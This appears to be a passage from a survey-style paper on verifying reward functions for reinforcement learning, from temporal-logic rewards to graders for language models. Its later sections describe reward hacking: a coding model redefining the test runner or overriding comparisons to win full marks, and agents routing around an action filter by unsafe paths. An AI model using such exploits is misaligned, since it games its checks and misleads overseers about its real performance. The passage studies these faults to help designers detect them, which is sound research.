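Researchers who generate a reward from a formula can rely on a theorem instead of checking the reward. For tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$, the theorem is almost trivial. The program gives a reward of 1 after step $H$ if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of satisfying the formula. Discounting doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it shrinks every reward by the same factor. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove this in two sentences. Checking such a reward separately is unnecessary if the program that computes it is correct.

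Because such a sparse reward makes learning slow, Jothimurugan and colleagues go on to describe denser ones. Their example for a robot that has to reach region $B$ is

$$r(s,a) = -\mathrm{dist}(s, B)$$

which the theorem no longer covers. Suppose the robot starts 10 metres from $B$ and moves 1 metre per step, and that hitting an obstacle ends the episode. If the robot drives to $B$, it collects −10, −9 and so on down to −1, a total of −55. If it hits an obstacle on the first step, it collects only −10. Without a collision penalty of more than 45, crashing immediately is better than reaching the goal. A designer who took the theorem as a reason not to check would miss this.

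Designers also have to write rewards by hand when a formula covers only part of the task. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must periodically return to its charging station. On its own, this formula makes staying at the station forever an optimal policy. They suggest combining it with an ordinary reward for collecting and organising objects, to encourage the robot to leave. No formula determines that reward, so theorems about translating formulas into rewards do not apply to it. If the robot is rewarded for each object it collects, for instance, it may gain by putting objects back and collecting them again, which it can do forever while still returning to the station on time.

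The belief that nothing is left to check is justified for some rewards in theory papers, but less often for rewards used in training. It also doesn't explain why so many entirely handwritten rewards go unchecked, since their designers have no theorem to rely on.

### What papers report

Research incentives may explain more. The tutorial's experiments compare up to eight learning methods on navigation tasks of increasing length and plot the probability of satisfying the specification against the number of samples. A method looks good if its curve rises early and ends high. A designer could spend a week proving properties of the reward, and the plots would not reflect that work unless the agent also learned better.

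Even papers that verify rewards present their results this way. Gu mainly compares training times. Without a shield, training took 15.1 seconds and 20 episodes with the reward automaton, compared with 310.8 seconds and 500 episodes with the ordinary reward function. These figures show that the automaton is a useful training signal, but not that the checks made the reward more correct. The evaluation of MoVEMo likewise reported laps and episodes without describing the bugs found. Reporting how many faults were found before training, and how much effort each took to find, would be more informative about verification.

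Satisfaction rates provide some information about the reward, because an agent trained on a badly wrong reward will usually score poorly. But a researcher who sees a low score is likely to adjust the reward and train again, as the driving teams that Knox and colleagues questioned did. The published curve then shows only the results for the final reward.

There is evidence against this explanation too. Hahn and colleagues published their counterexample to the Rabin scheme, and Alur, Yang and their colleagues published proofs that there are things no translation or learner can do. So the field accepts papers about flaws in rewards, at least when they contain a general theorem. Checking one particular reward produces a much smaller result, and a designer who finds and corrects a mistake before training may never mention it. Checks may therefore be more common in practice than in print, though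 the driving teams' answers suggest otherwise.

Of the explanations so far, incentives best fit the cases where a check would have taken only minutes, but the evidence is indirect. Testing this explanation properly would mean asking researchers why they did not check their rewards, or looking at how reviewers respond to papers that report such checks.

### Learned rewards

Many rewards now have no finite-state form. A learned reward is typically a neural network, often trained on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. This limits how widely methods like MoVEMo apply, but it cannot explain why handwritten driving rewards go unchecked.

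The lack of a finite-state form need not prevent verification of a small reward network, because tools that compute bounds on the output of a policy network can do the same for a reward network. The task is also easier, because a property of the reward at a single step involves one evaluation of the network, whereas a claim about a policy involves one for every step of the run. For example, if a reward network takes speed and distance as inputs, a tool could try to prove that the reward is negative whenever the distance is below 2 metres.

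This approach does not extend easily to the reward networks for language models. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many tools work only on shallow or moderately deep networks of simple types, though researchers have begun to analyse transformers, the type behind most language models. Stating the property to be verified is a harder problem. Distance is one of the driving network's inputs, so "below 2 metres" defines a clear set of cases, but nobody knows how to define honest answers in terms of the text a language model produces.

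Another option is to infer a reward machine from data, which produces a finite object that people can inspect and model checkers can analyze. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) encodes the inference problem as a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some machine of the required kind reproduces all the observed rewards. The proof guarantees that the inferred machine agrees with the data, so if the original reward function rewarded a crash, the machine does too, although the fault may be easier to see.

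*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers the reward machine from an agent's behaviour instead. The paper proves that the inferred machine leads to the same policy as the true one for every history up to a chosen length, but notes that this does not always guarantee the same policy for longer histories. With a length of 5, for example, the method might not distinguish a reward that changes after the sixth visit to a room from one that never changes.

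### Graders for language models

Language models that write code or proofs often learn from a grader, a program that runs tests or a verifier on each answer. For tasks without a mechanical test, a second language model may grade the answers. Developers write these rewards in ordinary code or in a prompt, and often find faults by inspecting what the model has learned.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) bases its reward on the verifier for the programming language Dafny. The model's average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 before training to 0.539 at the end, though it had been higher earlier in training. Its final average on the training problems was 0.752.

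The reward comes in stages, so the average alone does not show how many answers pass the verifier. If an answer earned 0.5 for compiling and 1 for passing, an average of 0.539 could mean that 54% of answers pass and the rest earn nothing, or that every answer compiles and only 8% pass. The study therefore checks the reward after training, by looking at whether the gains come from genuine verification or from strategies that exploit the stages.

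Models learn to exploit graders, as the weak specifications in *Re:Form* show. A coding model can also learn to redefine the function that runs the tests, if the grader runs that function in the same program as the model's answer. A designer can check for this fault before training, with one run of the grader and no formal methods, by submitting an answer that solves nothing and redefines the function. If the grader gives that answer full marks, the reward is wrong.

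A designer could also include temporal logic in the reward, for instance by giving no reward to any run that violates $\mathsf{G}\,\neg edit\_tests$, which forbids the agent from ever editing the tests. The label $edit\_tests$ would be the weak point, because an agent can change a test's result without touching the test file, for example by changing how its own objects respond to a comparison.

Research on language-model agents has mostly applied temporal logic to the agents' actions rather than their rewards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents. It defines a safety property as a temporal-logic formula about a plan, the sequence of actions the agent commits to. A typical rule is that the agent must authenticate before it accesses data. The review's research questions cover translating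 requirements into formulas, verifying plans, blocking unsafe actions and the strength of the evidence, but not the reward on which the agent was trained. None of its eight main search strings contains "reward" or "training", so the review cannot show that nobody has applied temporal logic to these rewards.

The review suggests why deriving such rewards from ordinary language would be risky. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A reward generated from a wrong translation would train the agent to pursue the wrong task.

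Restricting actions also has problems. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions, in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. The agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a safety violation in most settings, because they switched to unsafe routes that the filter did not block. One possible reason is that blocking an action does not change what training has taught the agent to pursue. Dantas and colleagues caution that the filter result comes from a single study and needs independent replication.
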